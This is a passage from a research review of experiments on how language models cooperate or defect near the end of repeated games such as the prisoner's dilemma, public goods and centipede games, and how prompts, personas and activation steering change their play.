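Mentioning a stopping probability can change how a model plays for reasons that have little to do with the expected length of the game. According to Pal and colleagues, the supplement to Akata and colleagues' study reports that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, even a very small one. GPT-4o still cooperated in the first round at every probability Pal and colleagues tried. Comparing a prompt that states a probability with one that doesn't may therefore measure the model's reaction to the mention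 itself, so it is safer to compare prompts that state different probabilities.

Pal and colleagues also tested a one-shot game, in which they removed every mention of rounds and added "There is no further interaction with the other agent." Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all 50 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 8, and Llama in all 50. Claude had always cooperated in the first round when the game had a 50% chance of continuing, so it does respond to whether the game can continue, but apparently to nothing else about the future.

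This makes it more puzzling that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperated in the last of ten announced rounds, where no further interaction was possible either. They may have been rewarding a partner who had cooperated nine times, which was impossible in the single-round game, or they may not have worked out that round 10 was the last. If they still cooperated when the round-10 prompt included the sentence about no further interaction, the second explanation would be much less likely.

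## Whether models reason backward from the end

GPT-5 cooperated in the first nine rounds of a game announced to last ten, then defected in the tenth. Defecting in the last round doesn't require backward induction, though a player who had reasoned backward from the end might play the same way. Backward induction begins only when a player defects in round 9 because it expects its partner to defect in round 10. A model could also defect in the last round because it remembers what textbooks recommend.

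### Four explanations of the last move

A model may calculate its move from the payoffs and the number of rounds left. It may recall that game theorists associate games of fixed length with defection, and defect without calculating anything. It may value cooperation for its own sake. Or it may react to earlier moves and ignore the end.

Suppose a partner has cooperated for nine rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows what each explanation predicts for round 10 in the ordinary game and after four changes.

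| Version of the game | Calculates | Recalls "fixed length, so defect" | Values cooperation | Reacts to past moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known end, usual payoffs | Defects | Defects, as in earlier rounds | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Hidden end | Depends on its guess about the end | Cooperates more in all rounds | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Defecting on a cooperator pays 2 in round 10 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
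| Defecting on a cooperator pays 500 in round 10 | Defects | Defects | May defect | Cooperates |
| Partner defected in round 9 | Defects | Defects | May still cooperate | Defects |

GPT-5 defected only in round 10, and only when the prompt announced a fixed length, so neither a commitment to cooperation nor a reaction to past moves can explain its defection. A general association between fixed length and defection doesn't fit either, because it would have lowered cooperation from the start. But GPT-5 may have learned the narrower rule of defecting in the last round. In the table, that rule and calculation lead to different moves only when defecting pays 2, and none of the experiments above changed the payoffs this way.

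Researchers could test for backward induction by telling a model that its partner will defect in round 10 whatever happens. Cooperating in round 9 would then bring no later reward, so a model that reasons backward should start defecting in round 9, while one that follows a rule to defect in the last round should still wait until round 10. Two copies of GPT-5 waited until round 10 to defect, but this doesn't show that they couldn't reason backward. Neither knew the other's plans, and waiting was the better choice if each thought the other would probably copy its previous move.

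### A public goods game with an announced last round

Po Han Teo, an independent researcher, tried to separate calculation from recall in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft of June 2026. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Four copies of the same model played a ten-round public goods game. In each round, each copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor lost 0.6 tokens for each one it gave.

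In one version, the prompt announced ten rounds. In another, it stated an 80% chance of a further round after each one. That is enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation. If everybody contributes everything, each player earns 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens per round. A player who keeps its tokens while the others contribute earns 20 + 60 × 0.4 = 44, and if nobody contributes, each earns 20. If the others respond to a single failure to contribute by never contributing again, the required continuation probability is

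(44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5.

The 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens per round when the end was uncertain than when it was known, depending on the temperature. The smaller models, and models of every size without that training, contributed about the same in both cases.

Teo then added the sentence "This is the final round." The 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature, and Teo treats the exception as noise. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation associated with the type of game rather than working out its move from its position in the game.

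The result shows that the model did not act on the announcement, but not that it was unable to calculate its best move, because the prompt never told it to earn as many tokens as possible. A model that could calculate that move but played fairly toward its group would have made the same choices. Teo did include an instruction to maximize tokens in a competitive version of the game, but tested the game's length with the neutral wording. Combining the competitive wording with the final-round sentence would be a better test.

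The final-round prompt in the appendix gives the game's length as ten rounds, lists the results of two, and then describes the current round as the final one. This doesn't matter if the appendix shows a shortened example. But if the model received this text, the prompt was contradictory, and the model may have had good reason not to treat the round as the last.

The evidence for recall is weaker than the evidence that the model ignored the last round. A model could contribute more under an uncertain end because it roughly weighed the value of future rounds. It could also have responded to incidental wording, such as the number 10, which appears twice in the ten-round prompt and might draw answers on a scale from 0 to 20 toward the middle. Teo also wrote a prompt that refers only to "a series of rounds", but doesn't report its results separately. Those results would help show whether announcing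 ten rounds lowers contributions or stating an 80% chance of continuing raises them.

The model's behaviour is at least partly a reaction to the other players. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model how much the others would contribute, it gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from them. In a group of copies that all respond this way, contributions can stay level to the end without the copies recalling any rule about finite games.

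Teo's other game hints at how far the model can reason. Each of 18 players picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. At every temperature, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 44.44, which is 100 × 2/3 × 2/3. The standard textbook argument reaches that number in two steps. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.67, so nobody should pick more than that, and if nobody does, nobody should pick more than 44.44. Continuing the argument leads to 0. The model may have taken two steps and stopped, or it may have remembered the number.

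Teo's models differ from the ones that defect at the end in more than size. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and the prompts asked for only a number, so the models could not write out a calculation. A newer model of the same size, or the same model allowed to write out its reasoning, might behave differently. Teo acknowledges that the results need checking in other model families.

### Centipede games

In a centipede game, two players take turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger part of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passes. The game tests backward induction more directly than the prisoner's dilemma, where even a player who never thinks ahead earns more in each round by defecting.

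*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a centipede game with six decisions. A shared sum starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. The player who takes gets 75% of the sum, and the other player gets the rest. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" version and split the sum equally in the "fair-end" version.

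| Decision | Player | Payoff from taking | Payoff from passing if the other player takes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | B | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 40 |
| 4 | B | 120 | 50 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 60 |
| 6 | B | 180 | – (0 in the zero-end version, at most 140 in the fair-end version) |

In both versions, a selfish Player B takes at decision 6. Player A should therefore take at decision 5, which gives 150 instead of 60. The same reasoning applies at each earlier decision, so Player A should take 30 at decision 1. But the best first move depends on what A expects B to do later. If A expects B to pass at decision 2, A does better to pass first and take 90 at decision 3.

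A model that always takes has not necessarily reasoned backward from the end. It may just take the larger share whenever it can. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B took almost every time at most of the decisions, which Saponara and colleagues describe as highly rational in the game-theoretic sense. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed a test of the rules less than 23% of the time, so they seem unlikely to have reached the theoretically correct answer by working through six decisions.

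GPT-5.1 passed at every decision in the fair-end game, but in the zero-end game it became much more likely to take, only in the second half. Taking pays the same in both games, so any difference before decision 6 must come from the ending or how the prompt describes it. GPT-5.1 seems to have looked ahead without playing selfishly. A selfish player would have expected Player B to take at decision 6 in either game, so the fair split would not have changed its choices.

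Results for the other models were mixed. GPT-5.4 consistently took from decision 3 onward, which could reflect limited backward reasoning or an expectation that the other player would pass early on. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B were less likely to take at decision 4 than at the decisions around it, which backward induction doesn't predict. Most models behaved similarly in both versions. They also behaved similarly whether the prompt made them participants or asked them to predict a participant's choice, so their moves may not express their own preferences.

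Saponara and colleagues then gave the models profiles based on people's social value orientation, a measure of how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff relative to their own. On average, the models took less often with more prosocial profiles at every decision except the last one of the zero-end game. There, they took more than 80% of the time whatever the profile, and slightly more often with prosocial profiles. Passing would have left both players with nothing, while taking gave them 180 and 60. If the models had merely associated "prosocial" with passing, they would have passed there too.

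This suggests that the models can work out the consequences of a final move, even though Saponara and colleagues ran them without reasoning and used only the probabilities of the first token of each answer. But working this out takes only one step, and in this case selfish and generous players should do the same thing.

### What models write about the end

Models often explain their moves, and some explanations look like direct evidence that they reason about the end. Affonso reports that the Gemini 3 models often wrote about "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. Affonso takes this as evidence that the models had been building a reputation to exploit at the end.

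The change in vocabulary is weak evidence that models reason backward from the end. A model that switches from cooperating to defecting will naturally write "defect" more often, whatever made it switch. The paper's chart of word frequencies also shows averages for each model, not for each round, so we can't see how large or sudden the change was. It would be more informative to count how often the models wrote in round 10 that their opponent could no longer retaliate, and to check whether they had mentioned in earlier rounds a plan to defect in round 10.

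The prompts labelled the two moves with neutral letters, so a model that uses the word "defect" has probably recognised the prisoner's dilemma. This makes it harder to rule out that the model is recalling a standard answer.

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations from games with random endings. These show whether a model connects the expected length of the game with its choice, but not how it reasons about a known last round. Two language models coded a sample of the explanations and agreed 84% of the time on whether one mentioned the time horizon. The table shows how often the Gemini and OpenAI models cooperated when their explanation did or didn't mention it, with the number of explanations in brackets.

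| Stated chance of ending | Gemini, mentioned | Gemini, not mentioned | OpenAI, mentioned | OpenAI, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% (696) | 85% (381) | 93% (380) | 87% (272) |
| 25% | 63% (120) | 82% (98) | 82% (55) | 78% (74) |
| 75% | 1% (146) | 0% (2) | 100% (3) | 100% (7) |

At 25%, Gemini's cooperation rate was 19 points lower when it mentioned the horizon, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the figures seem to combine an older Gemini model with a newer one that cooperated much more. If the older model mentioned the horizon more often, that alone could produce a gap. At 75%, Gemini almost always mentioned the horizon, so there are too few responses without a mention to compare.

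The paper's figures for how often the models mentioned the horizon are also inconsistent. One table gives Gemini's rate as 95%, but the counts above, combined with those from another tournament, imply 70%. For the OpenAI models, the two figures are 76% and 58%. Gemini mentions the horizon more often than the OpenAI models in both sets of figures.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the explanations are part of how the models decide. A model writes its explanation before its move, so the explanation is part of the text it is continuing when it chooses and could influence the move. This order does not show that the explanation did influence the move, because the stated chance of the game ending could have shaped both. A model that was already likely to defect might also write an explanation that supports defecting.

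Some of their evidence for a causal link is close to circular. After an opponent defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76% of the time when their explanation discussed the opponent's strategy, and never when it didn't. But it is hard to justify retaliation without mentioning what the opponent did, and one of the two models used to code the explanations counted almost any such mention as a discussion of strategy.

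Better evidence comes from the one case in which Gemini overestimated how long a match would last and cooperated, consistent with that estimate. But the error might have been a rationalisation. Researchers could test this by stopping a model just before it gives its move, correcting the estimate in its explanation, and letting it continue. If it then defected, the explanation must have affected its move.

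### Longer reasoning and longer histories

A simpler experiment compares the same model with and without written reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), among others, found that reasoning models can cooperate less than other models, as reported in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as a tendency toward choices that are rational for the individual but harmful for the group.

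However, models can cooperate less without reasoning backward. In a public goods game, a player can work out that contributing loses money even if it ignores how many rounds remain. If reasoning led models to use backward induction, we would expect reasoning to lower cooperation more near a known end than in the same rounds of a game with a hidden end. A general fall in cooperation would show only that the models had become more selfish or better at analysing a single round.

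Liu and colleagues also removed written reasoning in their own experiment, where the end of the game could hardly have played a role. They had copies of seven open models play each other in four social dilemmas, and told them that after every round there was a 99% chance of another. At any point in such a game, a player can expect 99 more rounds on average. Judging by the number of reasoning texts, every game appears to have run for 500 rounds. With a real 1% chance of stopping after each round, fewer than one game in a hundred would last that long. The prompt told the models to aim for long-term rewards. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

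In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer. Liu and colleagues call this the memory curse. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, only two of the seven models showed a clear decline.

| Past rounds visible | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 85% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 12% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 94% | 91% | 85% |
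| Each of the other five models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection sets off retaliation, which stays in the record and makes further retaliation more likely. A model that sees only two past rounds soon no longer sees the dispute and can start cooperating again.

One experiment used a trust game and replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The prompt stayed the same length, but cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. The rise was smaller when more real rounds remained. So the content of the record, not just its length, caused much of the decline in cooperation. This result is strong evidence that models react to past moves, though it may partly reflect a tendency to continue whatever pattern the record contains.

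Removing the written reasoning often reduced the decline. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time without reasoning but only 6.9% of the time with it. Liu and colleagues took this comparison from the game in which the model had the most trouble cooperating. That must have been the trust game, since Llama cooperated fully in the other three even when it reasoned. They chose the games for their other two examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Gemma 3 12B, the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same history length, all three models cooperated in every round even when they reasoned. Reasoning can therefore undermine cooperation even with no end in sight, but it doesn't do so in every game.

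In another experiment, they trained Mistral 7B on explanations that emphasised long-term consequences. Its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds rose from 85% to 100%, although all the training examples came from a public goods game. This comes closer than counting words to showing that reasoning affects choices. But 98% of the explanations that met their selection criteria ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate.

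The words in a model's explanation can also be a poor guide to its move. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were among the models that kept cooperating at high rates while mentioning defection in up to about 90% of their explanations.

The memory curse could make cooperation decline late in a ten-round game for reasons unrelated to the game's end. If the prompt includes the full record, it contains no past rounds in round 1 and nine in round 10. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell most sharply over a similar range, between three and ten visible rounds. But its averages come from 500-round games, which leave far more time for an accidental defection to start a dispute, so the effect would probably be smaller in ten rounds.

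The growing record of past rounds could plausibly explain a gradual decline in cooperation in some models, but not a sudden collapse in round 10, when the record is only one round longer than in round 9. Repeating the game with a hidden end would separate the effect of the longer record from the effect of knowing when the game ends.

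## How instructions, framing and personas change the last rounds

A single added sentence can make a cooperative model defect in every round. It is much less clear whether instructions change how a model reacts to the end of a game. Most studies of instructions and personas report only how often a model cooperates over a whole game. In a ten-round game, a model that defects only in the last round has the same 90% cooperation rate as one that defects only in round 3.

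### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues repeated their main experiment with one sentence at a time added to the neutral prompt. They again asked for each move 50 times, and the prompt still mentioned only "several rounds", so none of these answers comes from a known last round.

In each cell below, the first number is how often the model cooperated after mutual cooperation, and the second is how often it cooperated after its partner exploited it.

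| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 13 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
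| "Think about winning" | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 50 / 50 | 50 / 2 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 4 |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 50 / 0 | 50 / 48 | 50 / 3 | 50 / 1 | 50 / 0 |
| "Be a saint" | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 0 |

All five models almost always defected when instructed to exploit the other agent. The only exceptions were in the first round, when GPT-5 cooperated 7 times and Llama 11 times.

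The instruction to get more points than the other agent changes the effective payoffs. A player that is trying only to maximize its lead gains 5 by defecting on a cooperator, loses 5 by cooperating with a defector, and gains nothing when both make the same choice. It has no reason to cooperate in any round, so the last round is no different from the others. Llama still kept cooperating after rounds in which both players had cooperated.

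The most interesting instruction is "Maximize your own number of points", because the neutral prompt already defines the final reward as the total number of points. After mutual cooperation, Claude gave 50 cooperative answers under the neutral prompt but none when asked to maximize its points. Gemini and GPT-4o also defected most of the time when given this instruction. For these three models, cooperation under the neutral prompt poorly predicts what they do when points are the stated goal. This makes it more plausible that Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the last of ten announced rounds partly because nobody had told them to maximize their score.

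But constant defection is a questionable way to maximize points over several rounds. With this instruction, two copies of Claude would earn 1 point each per round, compared with 3 under the neutral prompt. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation, so two copies of either model would continue to earn 3 each. GPT-5's answers fit a strategy of seeking points through cooperation while the game goes on, which is also how it played the ten-round game.

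The word "maximize" has different effects in different experiments. Payne and Alloui-Cros told GPT-4o mini to maximize its total score, and it kept cooperating even when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round.

Pal and colleagues used none of these sentences in their ten-round games. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to those games would be most informative for Llama, which still cooperated after mutual cooperation when given this instruction. If it also did so in round 10, the lack of a stated goal could not explain its cooperation in the last round. The test would be less informative for Claude, because if Claude responded as it did here, it would defect from round 1 and there would be no cooperation to break down at the end.

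The cooperative sentences had similar effects on all five models, except after exploitation. With each sentence, every model cooperated 50 times out of 50 in the first round, after mutual cooperation, and after mutual defection. But "Think about fair outcomes" made Gemini forgive a partner who had just exploited it, while the other models almost always retaliated. "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" contains no instruction to tolerate exploitation, but it made Claude and GPT-4o cooperate unconditionally, so they would earn nothing against a partner who always defects.

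These differences could affect cooperation in round 10 even if a model ignores the end of the game, because a more forgiving model will cooperate more often in the last round with partners who defected earlier. To find out whether an appeal to fairness prevents end-game defection, researchers would need the conditional final-round rate, which leaves out players whose partners have just defected.

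### The story around the game

Researchers can also change the story around a game without changing the goal. Lorè and Heydari presented the same games as a meeting between two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a conversation between colleagues competing for a promotion, or a chat between friends. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5's choices varied considerably with the story. The story had little effect on GPT-4's choices except in the prisoner's dilemma, where its cooperation was at the maximum between friends and at the minimum in the other three settings.

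GPT-4 was also insensitive to smaller changes in wording. Pal and colleagues note that Akata and colleagues renamed the moves and replaced points with dollars or coins, but GPT-4 still refused to cooperate after a single defection. It did become more forgiving when the prompt warned that the other player could make mistakes.

The same review covers an experiment by Backmann and colleagues, who wrote moral versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation was also the ethical choice. None of the models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5, cooperated consistently.

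These results concern overall behaviour, not the last round. But they suggest a complication for experiments with a known end, because a story can imply future meetings that the rules don't mention. Friends will presumably meet again after the tenth round, and two chief executives in the same industry may too. A model that cooperates in round 10 of such a game may still understand that it can't earn any points afterwards. Adding the sentence from Pal and colleagues' one-shot game that rules out further interaction would remove much of this ambiguity.

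### Cooperative and selfish characters in a three-player game

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to combine personas with a known end in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. Three copies of the same model played a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round, each copy either contributed 10 points to a common pool or kept them. The program multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the three copies.

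| Multiplier | Net cost of contributing | Each player's gain if all three contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.33 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.33 | 19 |

A selfish player keeps its points in the last round whatever the multiplier, but with a multiplier of 2.9 it gains only a third of a point by doing so.

The prompt stated the total number of rounds and the current round, and told the model to maximize its personal payoff. It also gave the model a cooperative or selfish personality. The cooperative personality therefore conflicted with the instruction to maximize payoff, at least in the last round.

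Huynh and colleagues ran the game in English and Vietnamese, and their curves average 8 runs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 10 for Mistral Large and 6 for GPT-4o. In most conditions, between 40% and 60% of players contributed at first, and contributions then declined. Contributions were higher with larger multipliers, both early and late in the game. The decline was fairly smooth in English, while in Vietnamese contributions often fell steeply in the first few rounds.

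Huynh and colleagues say contributions collapse in the final rounds and describe an "end-game alignment toward defection". But the decline started early, so the players may have been reacting to each other, as people often do in this game. The researchers didn't run the same games with the number of rounds hidden, although their software allows it.

One measure of instability near the end is how often the three players disagreed. The match was 100% if all three made the same choice and about 66%, a mismatch of one third, if only two did. Mistral's mismatch fell almost to zero by round 10. Mismatch also fell substantially for Claude and GPT-4o, but ended slightly higher than Mistral's.

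This measure can't distinguish three players who all contribute from three who all keep their points. It also falls automatically as contributions become rare. Suppose each player contributes with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they do not all agree is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

Since each disagreement counts as one third, the expected mismatch is p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is 50% and 9% when p is 10% or 90%. So Mistral's mismatch could have approached zero just because each player became very unlikely to contribute, without any coordination between them.

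Huynh and colleagues separate round-by-round results by personality only for mismatch. Mismatch dropped sharply after round 1 and stayed near zero with selfish characters, but it remained higher and declined gradually with cooperative ones, most slowly for Claude. Some cooperative characters were therefore still contributing late in the game after others had stopped.

Selfish characters contributed an average of about 2% with Claude, 1% with Mistral and zero with GPT-4o. Huynh and colleagues take Claude's 2% as a sign of a prosocial tendency that persists despite a selfish instruction, but a difference of one or two percentage points is weak evidence with so few runs. The GPT-4o figure is also hard to reconcile with the mismatch curve. If GPT-4o never contributed, its copies agreed from the start, so their mismatch could not have dropped after round 1. Perhaps the two results come from different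 sets of games.

If selfish characters hardly ever contributed, the decline from 40–60% must have come almost entirely from cooperative ones, so a cooperative personality delayed the fall in contributions but didn't prevent it. We can't tell whether these characters were responding to the approaching end, to the instruction to maximize their payoff, or to other players who kept their points. The last is especially plausible if some groups mixed the two kinds of character. Contribution curves for groups of three cooperative characters would help distinguish these explanations, especially if compared with curves for the same groups when the end is hidden.

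The paper's two-player results are also a reason not to assume that cooperation generally declines near a known end. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the same two kinds of character, Claude 3.5 Haiku's choices moved gradually toward cooperation. According to Pal and colleagues, the prompt announced exactly ten rounds in these games too. The curves combine both languages and all pairings of personalities, so they don't show which characters became more cooperative.

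### Roles, backstories and personality traits

Phelps and Russell ran an earlier and much larger persona experiment with three versions of GPT-3.5. They wrote three role descriptions for each of five groups and combined them with random variations in labels, order, pronouns and capitalisation to create 450 simulated participants. Each participant played six-round prisoner's dilemmas against four programs. Two always made the same move, and the other two played tit-for-tat, one starting with cooperation and the other with defection.

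The participants also played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. The table shows the average cooperation rate in the first game and the average share given away in the dictator game.

| Group | Example of a role | Cooperation over six rounds | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Selfless philanthropist | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | Community organizer | 62% | 38% |
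| Control | Helpful assistant | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | Shrewd businessperson | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | Ruthless equities trader | 34% | 3% |

Phelps and Russell expected selfish characters to cooperate at times to win their partner's trust, and then to defect to exploit it. This is a prediction about timing, but their analysis uses only the number of cooperative moves out of six. A player that exploits tit-for-tat only in round 6 makes five cooperative moves, and so does a player that defects once, by mistake, in round 2. The averages therefore can't show whether the selfish characters followed the expected pattern.

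In the dictator game, as in a last round, the other player can't respond. Models playing selfish and competitive characters gave away almost nothing in that game, but they cooperated in more than a third of their moves in the repeated game. They may have cooperated partly to get cooperation in return. However, the two games also differ in their payoffs and choices, and a dictator has no earlier moves by the recipient to reward or punish.

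Later studies describe characters by the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sakai and colleagues (2026) induced these traits in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 and had the models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the results, agreeableness could lead to cooperation in all three models, which raised concerns about exploitation.

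That summary concerns cooperation in general, not the final round. GPT-5 would be especially useful to test in that round, because it defected in the last round of every ten-round game that Pal and colleagues ran. If GPT-5 with an agreeable persona cooperated in round 10 of those games, the persona would have overridden its tendency to defect at the end.

Leon and colleagues wrote backstories for 20 characters, such as a cynical 38-year-old man and a 45-year-old woman who still trusts people after clients cheated her. Four small open models played these characters against GPT-4.1 mini, which had a fixed prompt. The players exchanged messages in European Portuguese before each of 15 rounds, which had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%.

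Cooperation depended a good deal on the model, with Ministral 3B and Phi-4 cooperating consistently and two Gemma models varying more. Characters whom the researchers classified as prosocial or principled cooperated most reliably, and those classified as analytical were more likely to exploit their partner. But only two of the 20 characters were analytical, and each character played one game for each combination of four models and two temperature settings, so the analytical group's result rests on 16 of the 160 games. These figures are also averages over whole games.

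Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies with an aggressive, neutral or cooperative attitude, and then turn them into computer programs. Researchers could read these programs to see whether they contain a special rule for the final round, instead of inferring one from a few moves. Pal and colleagues report that neutral and cooperative instructions led to similar behaviour in both models.

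### Changing activations instead of the prompt

Researchers can use a persona prompt to tell a model how to behave. They can also alter its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*.

The researchers first gave Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, pairs of texts that were identical except for an opening statement that its personality was either 100% or 0% agreeable. At each layer, they recorded how the activations differed between the two versions and extracted the main direction of difference. While the model played, they added a multiple of this direction to its middle-layer activations for every token it produced. They repeated the procedure for the other four traits and also steered the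 model away from each trait.

Mistral-Nemo then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against programs that always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. The prompt said that the game was "played repeatedly" but not for how long. Steering toward agreeableness had these effects on the median results:

| Measure | Without steering | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with a constant defector | 0% | 44% |
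| Cooperation when a random opponent returns to cooperation after defecting | 0% | 75% |
| Defection in response to a random opponent's defection | 100% | 25% |

When two copies played each other and could announce their moves beforehand, steering both toward agreeableness reduced their combined prison sentences by 60%. In this version of the game, two cooperators serve a total of 2 years per round, two defectors serve 6, and a mixed pair serves 5. Since 2 years is the minimum, a 60% reduction is possible only if the unsteered pair averaged at least 5 years per round, which means they rarely cooperated with each other.

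Ong and colleagues also tested two models without steering and found median cooperation of 70% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10% for Gemma 2 9B. They steered only Mistral-Nemo, so they couldn't tell whether the same method would work on a model that was more or less cooperative to begin with.

The experiment doesn't show whether steering affects end-game defection, because the end was hidden and the published rates cover whole games. Repeating it with a known end would be worthwhile, but steering's strong effect on retaliation would complicate the results. A tit-for-tat opponent would make them easier to interpret, because it never defects on a model that keeps cooperating.

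### The same persona in a different format

The effect of a persona can also depend on its format. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that the player was strategic and wanted to maximize its payoff, using a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with 30 runs per condition.

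Its cooperation rate differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats, which is far too much to attribute to chance with 30 runs. At least 66 of those points must come from rounds before the last. Even if every player cooperated in round 10 with one format and none did with another, the average over ten rounds would change by only 10 points.

It isn't clear which format made GPT-5.2 play the character more faithfully. A strategic player may cooperate for most of the game or not at all, depending on what it expects its partner to do. Both plans are defensible, and the change in format may have led GPT-5.2 to switch from one to the other.

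Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The change that moved GPT-5.2 by 76 points moved one of these models by only 1 point, so a format change that barely affects one model may decide the result for another. The researchers also varied the wording of the game's instructions and the way the prompt presented past rounds. Like the persona experiment, these tests measured average payoffs and cooperation rates, so they don't show how much play in the last round depends on wording or presentation.

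When researchers compare a selfish persona with a cooperative one near a known end, the main risk is that the two prompts differ in more than their meaning. A researcher who describes one character in a sentence and the other in a list, for example, might mistake an effect of the layout for an effect of the persona. Phelps and Russell reduced this risk by randomising many features of their prompts. Doing the same in games with a known end and in games with a hidden one would show whether a persona changes the last round under most wordings or only under the one the researcher chose.

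## The last rounds in groups and under deadlines

In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. The same is true of keeping money in the last round of the public goods games in Teo's experiment and the three-player persona study. But in some games, the group has to reach a shared target by a deadline. A player who gives nothing in the last round of such a game may be keeping money the group no longer needs, leaving others to pay, or making the group fail. To tell which, we need to know how much the group has already paid.

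### A target due by round 10

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had models play a collective-risk dilemma, a game introduced by other researchers in 2008 to study decisions about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then everyone sees all six contributions. If the pool holds at least 120 units after round 10, the players keep their remaining units. If it holds less, a catastrophe destroys all the players' remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

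The prompt states that the game lasts exactly ten rounds and gives the current round. It lists every past contribution but not the running total, so the model has to add them up to get the total. The main version of the prompt does not give the model a goal.

The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and versions of Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20 without a reasoning mode. Six copies of each model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from 0% to 100%. The models also played alongside each other and alongside programs with fixed rules.

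### When the last payment is worth making

Suppose all six players have paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds. The pool holds 6 × 18 = 108 units, and each player has 22 left. If the other five pay 2 again, a player who also pays 2 brings the pool to exactly 120 and keeps 20 units for certain. A player who pays nothing leaves the pool at 118 and keeps 22 units only if the catastrophe doesn't strike. Paying is better on average when

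20 > 22(1 − p), or p > 1/11 ≈ 9%.

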